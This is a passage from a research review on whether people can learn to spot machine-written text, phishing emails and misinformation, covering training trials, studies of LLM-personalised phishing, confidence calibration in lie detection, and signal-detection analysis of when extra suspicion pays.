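| Study | What people received | What they judged | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
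| Clark and colleagues | Three explained examples | Single passages, GPT-3 | 50% | 55% | 0.3 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | "Right" or "wrong" after each of 12 profiles | Single profiles, GPT-3 trained on real ones | 50% | 51% | 0.05 |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to ten essays | Single essays, GPT-2 to ChatGPT | 62% | 68% | 0.3 |
| Milička and colleagues | Both texts with their authors marked, after each of 17 pairs | Pairs of Czech texts, GPT-4o | 55% | 65% | 0.4 |
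| Kamali and colleagues | 30-minute illustrated course | Single images | 70% | 76% | 0.4 |
| Russell and colleagues | No lesson, but frequent use of chatbots for writing | Single articles, GPT-4o | 52% | 95% | 3.2 |

In four of the five experiments with a lesson or feedback, sensitivity (d′) rose by about 0.3 to 0.4, although the accuracy figures look quite different. Part of the reason is that Milička and colleagues showed readers pairs of texts. Comparing two texts is easier than judging one, because the reader only has to decide which seems more like a machine's, without setting a cut-off. In signal detection theory, 55% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 54% on single texts, and 65% corresponds to about 61%. Emails arrive one at a time, so the gain to expect from this feedback is nearer seven points than ten.

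The most likely explanation for the remaining gap between the Czech result and the null result in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment is that the profiles offered less to learn. Valid signs were rare in them, whereas GPT-4o is a chatbot with strong habits. Milička and colleagues also ran it at the setting that makes a model choose the most probable next word almost every time, which tends to produce repetition. In the example they print, a mushroom expert keeps saying what he loves about mushrooms. People might find it harder to learn to recognise the writing of a chatbot run at ordinary settings with instructions from a careful swindler.

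The kind of feedback probably matters as well. Being told "wrong" about a single profile gives a reader very little idea of what to change, which is how Hauch and colleagues explained the weak effect of feedback in lie detection. Putting a machine text next to a human one on the same subject shows the difference directly, but in Clark and colleagues' experiment, pairs like this, with explanations, helped readers less than single examples did. The experiment used only three pairs, which may be too few, and the machine texts came from GPT-3.

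Effort may explain some of the rest. Half the judgments in Jakesch and colleagues' later experiments took less than about 14 seconds, and Dugan and colleagues' students improved only when their scores counted. The bonus in Jakesch and colleagues' dating experiment did not help, but participants got no feedback, so they were trying harder with the same mistaken ideas.

Text length probably helps explain why Russell and colleagues' experts did so well, since they read whole articles. It cannot explain why the Czech readers learned and the profile readers did not, since all their texts were around 60 to 100 words.

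The effect of language is harder to assess. Milička and colleagues expected machine-written Czech to be easier to spot because models are trained on less of it. In Ramos's review, 576 readers of Hungarian stories were right 66% of the time, one of the better results for text. But Czech readers without feedback were barely above chance, so the language alone did not make the task easy.

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so they don't provide a controlled comparison. It is also unclear how long the gains last, because in the experiments on cue training and feedback above, people were tested in the same session as the lesson or soon after. A better test would randomly assign people to learn from a list of valid signs, labelled examples or both, use single messages from a current model, and test people again some weeks later.

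### What the skill is worth

Even if the gains last, they would not help much against scams. On the invented figures from the start, a flag from even a perfect judge of authorship raises the chance that a message is a scam only from 1% to 1.6%. A flag from a reader who keeps the sensitivity of the Czech feedback group, catching 61% of machine-written messages and wrongly flagging 39% of human ones, raises it to only 1.1%. A flag from a reader as good as the average expert in Russell and colleagues' first experiment would raise it to 1.55%, which is nearly as much as a perfect judge's but still a small increase.

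Recognising machine-written text is more useful when honest senders rarely use language models. If they use them for only 5% of their messages, as in the earlier example, a flag from the expert raises the chance of a scam to about 9%, while one from the Czech reader raises it to 1.4%. Even then, a short course would add very little, and only long experience would make a flag informative.

All these readers also knew that some of the texts came from a machine. Ramos's review includes a small experiment in which people chatted with a partner who might be a chatbot. Those who knew this judged correctly about 85% of the time, compared with about 52% for those who did not. People who have learned the signs still have to think to look for them, and a convincing message gives them little reason to.

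## Does training people against phishing work, now that machines write the messages?

Employers have taught people the signs of phishing on a far larger scale than psychologists have taught the signs of lying, and employers can see how people respond in their own inboxes. The usual method is embedded training, in which an employer sends its staff simulated phishing emails without notice, typically once a month. Anyone who clicks on the link sees a web page with a short lesson on how to recognise phishing. The method combines cue training with feedback, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake.

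### A trial with 19,789 hospital employees

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an unusually careful trial of embedded training. UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, sent its employees simulated phishing emails in eight months of 2023, using ten emails from a security company's library. It randomly assigned employees to five groups. People in four of the groups got a lesson whenever they clicked: a page of general tips, an interactive exercise with questions, or a version of either that pointed out the warning signs in the email they had fallen for. The control group got an error page.

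The control group matters because some of the emails drew far more clicks than others. A notice about a suspended email account fooled 1.8% of recipients into clicking, while one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the account email in June would see its click rate fall by 94%, even with no training in between.

Across the ten emails, the control group clicked 13.8% of the time on average and the trained groups 12.0%. The difference, 1.7 percentage points before rounding, is very unlikely to be chance, but it means training prevented only one click for every 58 phishing emails.

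Lessons that pointed out the signs in the email that had just fooled someone worked no better than general tips. Based on the published figures, the groups given tailored lessons and the groups given general ones both had an average click rate of 12.0%. If people clicked less because they had learned the signs, the tailored lessons should have worked better.

One reason for the small effect is that few people completed a lesson. In a typical month only about 10% of employees clicked, so the other 90% got no lesson. More than half of the visits to a lesson lasted under ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of the lessons. Ho and colleagues think this helps explain why laboratory studies of phishing training have had better results, since volunteers in one such study spent 15 minutes on the training.

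The average effect across a trained group may understate how much the lessons helped the people who saw them. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, so in a typical later month perhaps 30% of a trained group had seen a lesson. If the whole benefit came from those people, it was five or six percentage points for them. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with the view that embedded training works a little and reaches too few people.

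Even that benefit might come more from the reminder than from the lesson. Ho and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which employees who received training did no better than employees who received only emails warning of consequences if they failed again. Those emails did not teach employees any signs to look for.

The trial also tested employees only on phishing emails, so they could have clicked less just because they became slightly more suspicious of email in general. If not clicking counts as flagging an email, moving the cut-off for flagging by less than a tenth of a standard deviation would produce the whole difference.

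### The people who finished the lessons

In the same trial, employees assigned to interactive lessons who had finished at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had finished none. But among employees assigned to static pages of tips, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

Neither comparison is between randomly assigned groups. The hospital chose at random who would be offered an interactive lesson, but employees chose whether to finish it. People who answer every question in a security exercise are probably more careful with email anyway. Employees had to fall for several emails to complete several static lessons, so those who did were unusually easy to fool. The statistical model adjusted for the number of earlier failures, but that is an imperfect measure of susceptibility.

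Ho and colleagues argue reasonably that the interactive lessons taught something. If finishing a lesson only showed that someone was careful, people who finished a static lesson should also have done better, and they did not. But finishing an interactive lesson was a stricter test of carefulness, because it required answering every question, while finishing a static page took one click on a button at the bottom.

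Comparing the groups as randomly assigned is fairer. People in the two interactive groups clicked 12.0% of the time on average, and people in the two static groups 12.1%. Offering interactive lessons therefore gained the hospital almost nothing over offering pages of tips. But people finished only about a fifth of the interactive lessons, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit for those who finish. People offered static pages still clicked less than the control group, which counts against the idea that those pages do harm.

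### More clicks after training

An earlier randomized trial did find harm from training. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) worked with a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT, which sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees between July 2019 and October 2020. Half of the employees got a training page if they fell for an email. The page explained which signs they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional.

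The half who could get training clicked 3,593 times, and the other half clicked 3,087 times. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the click rates were about 6.1% and 5.2%. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document), with 2,730 in the half who could get training and 2,155 in the other. The company assigned people at random, so it is unlikely that the first half was simply more careless to begin with. In a survey after the trial, many of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, so Lain and colleagues suspect it gave people false reassurance.

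The company also placed warnings above some of the simulated emails. A short warning that an email looked suspicious cut clicks from 3,964 to 1,427. A longer one that listed the reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address, cut them to 1,289, which was not reliably better. As before, naming the signs added little to telling people to be careful. These figures probably overstate how well warnings work, because the company did not put them on legitimate emails that its filter found suspicious, so employees could have learned that a warning always meant a fake.

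Employees helped most by reporting suspicious emails, using a button in their email program. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. They found no sign that employees tired of reporting over the 15 months.

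Employees sent in 7,191 reports of emails that were not part of the exercise, and only about 18% of these emails were dangerous. Of the rest, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam. But software sorted most of the reports, and the company's specialists had to deal with only about 1.5 a day. Reporting can therefore work well even if most individual judgments are wrong, because a false alarm takes little work to handle and one early correct report can protect everyone who received the same email.

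### Grading the emails by difficulty

Training might help people spot some phishing emails but not others, and an average would hide this. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested this at an American financial technology company, using a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On this scale, an email is harder to spot if it has fewer visible flaws, such as spelling mistakes and odd web addresses, and if its story fits the recipient's work more closely.

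The company made the training mandatory. It assigned 6,023 employees to video lectures and a quiz, and 6,026 to the same lectures plus interactive exercises in spotting flaws. The control group had only 462 people because regulations required most staff to have training that year. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

People clicked more often on harder emails, with rates of 7.0% for easy ones, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Training made no detectable difference, with a click rate of 10.5% for trained employees and 9.8% for untrained ones. It also did not reliably change how many people reported the email.

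The control group was too small to show whether training reduces clicks, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one 3.5 points higher. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit like the 1.7 points in the hospital trial.

The experiment also offers weak evidence that training helps with the hardest emails. Training lowered clicks on hard emails by over nine points more than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis call the overall interaction between training and difficulty non-significant, although its p-value was 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But only about 170 people in the control group would have received a hard email, so the evidence rests on a few dozen clicks at most. The hospital trial doesn't support it either, since training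 there prevented an average of 1.8 clicks per 100 emails on the three most effective phishing emails and 1.7 on the other seven.

### Studies that find a benefit

The strongest evidence for training comes from continuous, compulsory programmes. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of a European group of companies through 2024. Each employee received up to ten simulated phishing emails, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. If the training caused that fall, mandatory training is far more effective than the voluntary training that Lain and colleagues tested.

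There was no untrained group, so the evidence that training caused the change is weak. The 31 emails' success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, and different emails went out in different months. When new employees joined, they were under 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks, so hiring also affected the figures.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, and they attribute this to immediate feedback. But most people who make a rare mistake would not repeat it in ten tries, even without feedback. If every employee had the same 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails and learned nothing, about 78% of those who fell for any would fall for exactly one. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, the share was 69%, although half the employees got no lesson and the other half got one that seemed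 to do harm.

Another study without an untrained group suggests the opposite. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 17 simulated campaigns at an American university. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the estimate cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of clicking.

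The same records give some evidence about what a lesson should contain. Repeat clicking was slightly more common after pages that marked the telltale signs in the email, and less common after pages that urged people to report suspicious emails or explained how such messages play on emotions and mental shortcuts. But each page accompanied only one phishing email, so these differences may be partly due to the emails.

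The table puts the five studies in order of when the emails went out.

| Study | Period | Employees | Untrained group, chosen at random | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydari and colleagues | 2016–2020 | 19,341 | None | 1.4 to 7.1 points more clicking after a click and its lesson |
| Lain and colleagues | 2019–2020 | 14,733 | About half | 6.1% clicked with training, 5.2% without |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 | 19,789 | About a fifth | 12.0% with training, 13.8% without |
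| Tóth and colleagues | 2024 | Over 1,300 | None | 8.5% fell for emails in January, 4.2% late in the year |
| Rozema and Davis | 2024–2025 | 12,511 | 462 people | 10.5% with training, 9.8% without |

In the three trials with a control group, the effect of training ranged from a 1.7-point reduction in click rates to a 0.9-point increase. The two studies without a control group produced the largest estimates, in opposite directions. Ho and colleagues note that some often-cited earlier workplace studies also reported falling failure rates without a true control group. Gains on tests of security knowledge tend to disappear, after four or five months in some studies and one month in another.

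### When a machine writes the email

The first two studies in the table ended before ChatGPT existed. The other three took place afterwards, but none was designed to test training against machine-written emails. The hospital and the financial company used templates from security companies. Rozema and Davis leave machine-written emails to future research and doubt that a difficulty scale based partly on visible flaws will still work on such emails.

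Whether the older results still apply depends on whether machine-written phishing fools more people. It seems not to when everyone gets the same email. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university. When the emails were generic, 3.9% of recipients clicked, whether people or language models had written them.

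*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for emails that appeared to come from inside an organisation, such as from a supervisor's hijacked account. In tests on about 9,000 university employees, a language model's emails worked as well overall as those of communications professionals, and better when the email exploited current events. In a follow-up survey of 34 employees who had entered data, the main reasons they gave were who the sender was and how relevant and urgent the email seemed.

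The comparison is less clear for spear phishing, which means phishing aimed at particular individuals. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked on emails by human experts, 54% on fully automated ones and 56% on automated ones that a person had edited, compared with 12% for a control email. But the experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, or about 25 per group, so it could have missed a true gap of 20 points between human and machine. A pilot study of text messages, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), was also small. Its 25 participants said they would be inclined to click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of those by novice human writers, a difference well within the margin of error.

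In the much larger experiment by Czybik and colleagues, phishing emails personalised by people worked better than those personalised by a program. The researchers gave the program only the recipients' email addresses. It searched the web for each address, took the first five results, used freely available language models to compile a profile, and wrote an email to match. These emails were clicked by 10.0% of recipients, compared with 24.2% for emails personalised by hand. Czybik and colleagues regard the 10.0% as a lower bound, because they did not tune the models or search very hard, and stronger models would probably do better.

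The automated emails cost about three cents each. Before language models, a scammer had to choose between sending a generic message to thousands of people and writing personal ones to a few. On these figures, 1,000 generic emails would get 39 clicks and 1,000 automatically personalised ones would get 100. Training in the hospital trial prevented about an eighth of clicks. If it did as well against personalised emails, it would prevent about 12 of the 100 clicks, far fewer than the 61 that personalisation would add.

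Personalisation could also weaken the reporting system that worked well for Lain and colleagues. Their simulated emails imitated mass campaigns, in which one report can identify hundreds of copies. If every recipient gets a different email, a report may protect only the person who reported it, unless the emails share a link or a sender that software can search for.

These results suggest that machine authorship matters mainly because it makes it cheap to research the target. They don't show that employees would click less if they could recognise a language model's style. Generic emails in that style did no better or worse than human ones, and employees who recognised it would still face the emails that a person had personalised, which were the most effective.

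### What makes people suspicious

In *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues studied why people do or don't believe machine-written phishing emails. They asked 180 American workers for details such as their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each worker eight phishing emails using different amounts of this information. Participants saw the emails in a survey and knew that all of them were fake.

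Even so, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails that mentioned only their workplace and 43.0% of those that used all the details. The table shows how often they mentioned some of the main features when explaining why they found certain emails the most or least convincing.

| Feature of the email | Made it more convincing | Made it more suspicious | Share suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
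| Channel (email, when a call or chat message would be normal) | 4 | 58 | 94% |
| What it asked for | 38 | 123 | 76% |
| Sender | 61 | 84 | 58% |
| Writing style | 152 | 174 | 53% |
| Urgency | 43 | 39 | 48% |
| Personal or work details | 220 | 109 | 33% |
| Benefit, favour or reward | 72 | 23 | 24% |

The channel a message came through and what it asked for raised suspicion most consistently. One participant would normally have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, instead of following a link. Others distrusted any request to confirm a password. More people complained about the style than about anything else, but style reassured people almost as often as it alarmed them. Some trusted a casual tone because their office was casual, while others distrusted greetings such as "Cheers". One participant thought "I hope this finds you well" was a sign of a scam,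 although the phrase is also common in honest email.

Participants were almost evenly split on urgency, which Gulf News's expert had called the new red flag, and some took a deadline as a sign that the email was real. Tóth and colleagues also found no meaningful link between urgency and whether employees fell for an email. Attackers may gain little from urgency, but readers who rely on it as a warning sign will miss many phishing emails that don't use it.

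Francia and colleagues included no honest emails, so their study shows what people distrust but not whether that distrust is justified. A request to confirm a password may also put people off a real notice from the IT department. Participants had been told to expect phishing, which employees at work usually have not. Participants' best reasons for suspicion also depended on local knowledge that a general list of signs could not include. A teacher's assistant who never handles lesson plans can see through a request for them, and an employee whose company always announces such things by phone can distrust an email about them.

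Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalised emails to awareness training, and Francia and colleagues suggest comparing training tailored to people's jobs with generic training. None of the five training studies in the earlier table tested either idea.

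## Does learning the signs make people overconfident or less watchful?

Employers judge phishing training by counting clicks and reports, but training can have effects that these counts don't measure. It could make employees overconfident in their judgments, less careful with emails that lack the signs they learned, or suspicious of honest senders.

### Confidence without accuracy

Judges are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, for example if they are right about 70% of the time when they feel 70% sure. In lie detection, the two are barely related. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined 18 independent samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, which is not significantly different from zero. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best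 Catch a Liar?*, a synthesis of 108 studies, found no significant link either. *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, a synthesis of 45 experiments in which adults judged children's statements, found a small positive correlation.

A near-zero correlation between confidence and accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people misjudge their own ability. If almost everyone's true accuracy is about 54%, scores on a 20-statement test will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and confidence can't predict that variation.

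In the 1997 synthesis, however, judges were more confident when they decided a message was truthful, whether or not it was. Someone who believes a scam may therefore feel more certain than someone who correctly suspects one, and so have less reason to call the sender and check.

Confidence can also fail to follow accuracy among people who judge fairly well. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 young adults to each judge two real videos and two deepfakes, which are videos that AI has generated or altered to show someone doing or saying what they did not. Participants were right about 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but their average confidence was almost the same for both (3.57 and 3.56 out of 5). Chen and Goh also report a wider gap between confidence and accuracy for deepfakes (0.32, against 0.24 for real videos, where 0 is perfect calibration).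 That comparison is less informative, because gaps of this size are hard to avoid when each person judges only two videos of each kind. Someone who is right three times in four and reports 75% confidence each time would have an average gap of about 0.28.

Most of the evidence that training itself inflates confidence comes from research on police interrogation. *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations* (Kassin, 2006) cites the standard manual of the Reid Technique, whose writers claim that trained investigators can tell truth from deception with 85% accuracy and advise that an interrogator needs "a great deal of inner confidence" in that ability.

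In *I'm Innocent!* (Kassin and Fong, 1999), sixteen people either committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting or vandalism, or did something similar but innocent, and then denied any crime under interrogation. Forty students watched the recordings. Some, chosen at random, had first studied the Reid signs from videotapes and written materials. The trained students were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their verdicts. Kassin adds that the training made them more inclined to judge suspects guilty.

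The extra confidence may come from having more reasons for a judgment. A list of signs gives people more things to notice, and each one feels like evidence whether or not it is valid.

The fall in accuracy is less certain than the rise in confidence. The experiment was small, its training was much shorter than a police course, and some other lessons based on the Reid Technique have improved accuracy. The rise in confidence has support from Masip and colleagues, who found that even a sham lesson made people more confident.

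Experienced police officers show a similar pattern. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed Kassin and Fong's recordings to 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario. Each investigator judged eight suspects, half of them guilty. The investigators were no better than students at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, but they were more confident and more likely to say that a suspect was lying. Investigators with more experience or special training were also more likely to say this than other investigators, but they were no more accurate.

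In Kassin, Meissner and Norwick's *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (2005), prisoners recorded true confessions to their own crimes and false confessions to other prisoners' crimes. Fifty-seven investigators believed 64% of the true confessions and 67% of the false ones, a d′ of about −0.1. Sixty-one students believed 63% of the true confessions and 46% of the false ones, a d′ of about 0.4. Yet the investigators were more confident, averaging 7.4 out of 10 compared with the students' 6.2. When the researchers told participants in another experiment that exactly half of the confessions were false, the investigators stopped leaning towards belief but became neither more accurate nor less confident.

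These comparisons cannot show that training made the officers overconfident, because officers differ from students in many ways. In the 2005 sample, investigators with special training were not significantly more confident than their colleagues. The evidence that training causes overconfidence therefore comes from the two experiments with students and sham lessons. Feedback may prevent overconfidence. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, people without feedback made most of their mistakes when they felt surest, and feedback largely removed this problem.

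### Trusting messages that lack the signs

If people are taught to look for spelling mistakes, whether they should trust a message without any depends on how many scams contain them. Suppose that half of all scams and a tenth of honest messages contain spelling mistakes, and that 1% of messages are scams. A message without mistakes has about a 0.56% chance of being a scam, so the reader is right to be slightly less wary of it.

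If scammers then start using language models and only 5% of scams contain mistakes, a message without mistakes has about a 1.06% chance of being a scam. Good spelling is then no reassurance. A reader who still relies on the old lesson will underestimate the risk by about half for the 95% of scams that contain no mistakes.

The closest parallel comes from research on news. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that when some false headlines carried a warning, people judged the headlines without one to be more accurate, which they called the implied-truth effect. The temptation to trust could be stronger for someone who looks for spelling mistakes in a message and finds none, because they have checked it themselves, while an unlabelled headline may be one that nobody has checked. But a teacher can explain that many scams lack the signs, which a warning label doesn't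 do.

Evidence from phishing training is mixed. In Lain and colleagues' trial, trained employees clicked more, and many said the training page made them feel safe. This fits the argument that learning the signs makes people overconfident, but the employees may have felt safe because they trusted the company to catch dangerous emails. Rozema and Davis's results suggest otherwise. If lessons about visible flaws gave false reassurance, training should have done worst on the hard emails, which had the fewest flaws. Instead, it seemed to help more with those than with easy ones, although the control group was too small to be sure.

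Experiments can easily miss false reassurance, because a lesson may also make people more suspicious in general. When a scam has none of the signs, reassurance makes people less likely to flag it while general suspicion makes them more likely to, so the two effects can cancel out.

A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two lessons of equal length. One would teach them to look for spelling mistakes and awkward grammar, and the other would warn them about scams without naming any signs. Everyone would then sort the same inbox of scams and honest messages, some with mistakes and some without. Researchers should present it as ordinary email, because people who expect scams will be on their guard whatever they have learned.

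If learning the signs gives false reassurance, people who had the first lesson will catch fewer well-written scams and feel surer that those messages are honest. A study would need nearly 400 people per lesson to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of these scams caught if each person judged one, and fewer people if each judged several.

### Suspicion of everything

Researchers have studied general distrust most closely through games that teach people how misinformation works. In Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, players build a following by spreading fake news and earn badges for using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. People have played it more than a million times. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about Covid-19. Both games rely on inoculation, the idea that seeing a weakened form of a trick helps people resist it later,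 as a vaccine helps the body resist a virus.

In the original studies, players rated true and false news items before and after a game. Their belief in false items fell, sometimes with a smaller fall in belief in true ones, and the researchers concluded that the games worked. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five of these papers. They treated each point on the seven-point rating scale as a possible cut-off and calculated the shares of true and false items rated above it. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well players tell true from false, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. A separate measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, with higher values meaning a greater readiness to call news false.

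The table shows the four experiments with reported results for both players and a control group, which played Tetris or no game. Each pair of figures gives the before and after values.

| Experiment | Discrimination, players | Discrimination, control group | Bias, players | Bias, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2020 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.07, 0.24 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Bad News, 2021 (first) | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.16, 0.14 | −0.21, −0.14 |
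| Bad News, 2021 (second) | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.05, 0.20 | −0.01, 0.03 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.05, 0.21 | 0.08, 0.11 |

In all four experiments, people who played the games became clearly more inclined to call news false, while the control groups changed much less. The players' ability to tell true news from false hardly changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people more sceptical of all news and may even be counterproductive.

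Their title is slightly too strong, because players' discrimination improved by 0.01 to 0.03 more than the control group's in every row. Each difference could be due to chance, but all four favour the players. A rise from 0.74 to 0.76 is a gain in d′ of about 0.09, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the better lessons in recognising machine-written text. Bad News may also cause some overconfidence, since it reportedly boosted players' confidence in the 2020 experiment.

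The games' best result in the reanalysis comes from 13,564 people who rated the same five items before and after playing Bad News. Their discrimination between true and false items rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the researchers had invented the three false items, while the two true ones were major news stories that many players already knew. People who are certain that a story is true will keep believing it even if they become more suspicious in general, so greater suspicion alone can raise the discrimination score.

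Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several of the games' original researchers, responded by having some players do exercises with feedback after Bad News. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, they report an experiment with 2,558 people in which discrimination improved slightly with the exercises (d = 0.06) but not without them (−0.05). The shift towards suspicion was about half as large with the exercises (0.16 against 0.35). In a further experiment, players discriminated better (0.19) and became slightly less inclined to call news false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, consider the gains in discrimination negligible.

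Seabrooke and colleagues also re-examined the strongest evidence for the game, a study of 1,002 people in India in which discrimination improved by 0.45. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the later set may have been easier. When they repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them, discrimination did not improve (0.04). Bias did not change reliably either, so the game does not always increase suspicion. However, in a Canadian study they cite, 353 undergraduates became more suspicious, but their discrimination did not improve either.

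A broader synthesis, which Seabrooke and colleagues also discuss, included inoculation methods other than games and found that inoculation helps people tell true information from false. But in the studies that both syntheses covered, it too found that players mostly came to believe real news less. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether the games improve judgment or just increase scepticism.

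Seabrooke and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results, and both also apply to lists of scam signs. First, the game teaches people to spot false news but gives them little help in recognising true news. Second, reputable newspapers use some of the same techniques as false news, such as polarising coverage. Hauch and colleagues' synthesis of lie-detection training supports the first reason, because it found that lessons in signs of truth helped most with judging honest statements.

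People can also become more suspicious without being taught the signs. In a study that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite, a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

Some people seem to distrust more selectively. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one machine-written conversation about exercise and mental health. Students who were more aware of the limits of their own health knowledge found the pseudoscientific versions less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but not the accurate one (−0.04). They were no better at recognising that an AI was involved. Each correlation is based on only 33 people, so the differences between them could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, doubting one's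 own knowledge protects people better than doubting every message, and a list of warning signs encourages only doubt about messages.

### When more suspicion is worth the price

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that failing to believe the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood. Rejecting the evidence for Covid-19 vaccines, for example, is more harmful than believing that 5G masts cause the disease. Seabrooke and colleagues add that most people see far more true news than false news, so extra scepticism mostly makes them doubt true stories. Scams are also much rarer than honest messages, but missing one can be expensive, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary phone call.

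The participants in the NEST-Phish experiment leaned slightly towards treating emails as legitimate. If a warning removed this lean without changing how well they could tell phishing from legitimate emails, they would catch 82.7% of phishing emails instead of 74.7%, but wrongly flag 17.3% of legitimate ones instead of 11.2%. The table shows what this would mean for 10,000 messages.

| Share of messages that are scams | Extra scams caught | Extra honest messages flagged | Worthwhile if a missed scam costs more than |
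|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 609 | 77 false alarms |
| 10% | 80 | 553 | 7 false alarms |
| 50% | 398 | 307 | 0.8 false alarms |

If checking a flagged message takes two minutes and people value their time at $20 an hour, a false alarm costs about 67 cents and 77 of them cost about $51. The cost of a missed scam has to be averaged over all missed scams, because people ignore many of the scams they fail to recognise. If one in 100 missed scams leads to a loss of $2,000, the average cost is $20, so the extra suspicion is not worthwhile when 1% of messages are scams. It is worthwhile for an accounts clerk who could lose $20,000 in the same way, because the average cost is then $200. But if people delete flagged messages without checking them, and an honest message is worth $10 to them on average, a missed scam would have to cost an average of about $770 to justify the extra suspicion.

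The signal detection model gives a general rule. The odds that a message exactly at the cut-off is a scam are the overall odds multiplied by e^(d′c). Flagging it pays if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a missed scam, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The best cut-off is therefore:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(honest messages ÷ scams) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed scam)]

With 99 honest messages for every scam, the neutral cut-off is best when a missed scam does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does 300 times as much harm, someone with the NEST-Phish participants' d′ of 1.9 should lean towards suspicion, catching about 94% of scams and flagging 36% of honest messages. If it does only 30 times as much, they should flag far fewer messages, catching about 63% of scams and flagging 6% of honest messages.

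The formula divides by d′, so a change in how bad a missed scam is relative to a false alarm moves the best cut-off much further for poor judges. Someone with the average d′ of 0.24 from lie-detection experiments should flag practically everything if a missed scam is 300 times as bad as a false alarm, and practically nothing if it is 30 times as bad. Such a person should decide whether to check a whole category of messages, such as requests for money, because their judgment of any one message adds almost no information.

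A false alarm is more serious when it means accusing a person. Kassin cites the English legal principle that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person, which makes a false alarm at least ten times as bad as a miss. Kassin accepts that extreme cases, such as questioning terrorism suspects who pose an imminent threat, might justify a different balance.

People may not need a list of signs to become more suspicious when that would be useful. In the confession experiments, just telling investigators what share of the confessions were false changed how readily they believed a confession.

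## Who gets wrongly accused?

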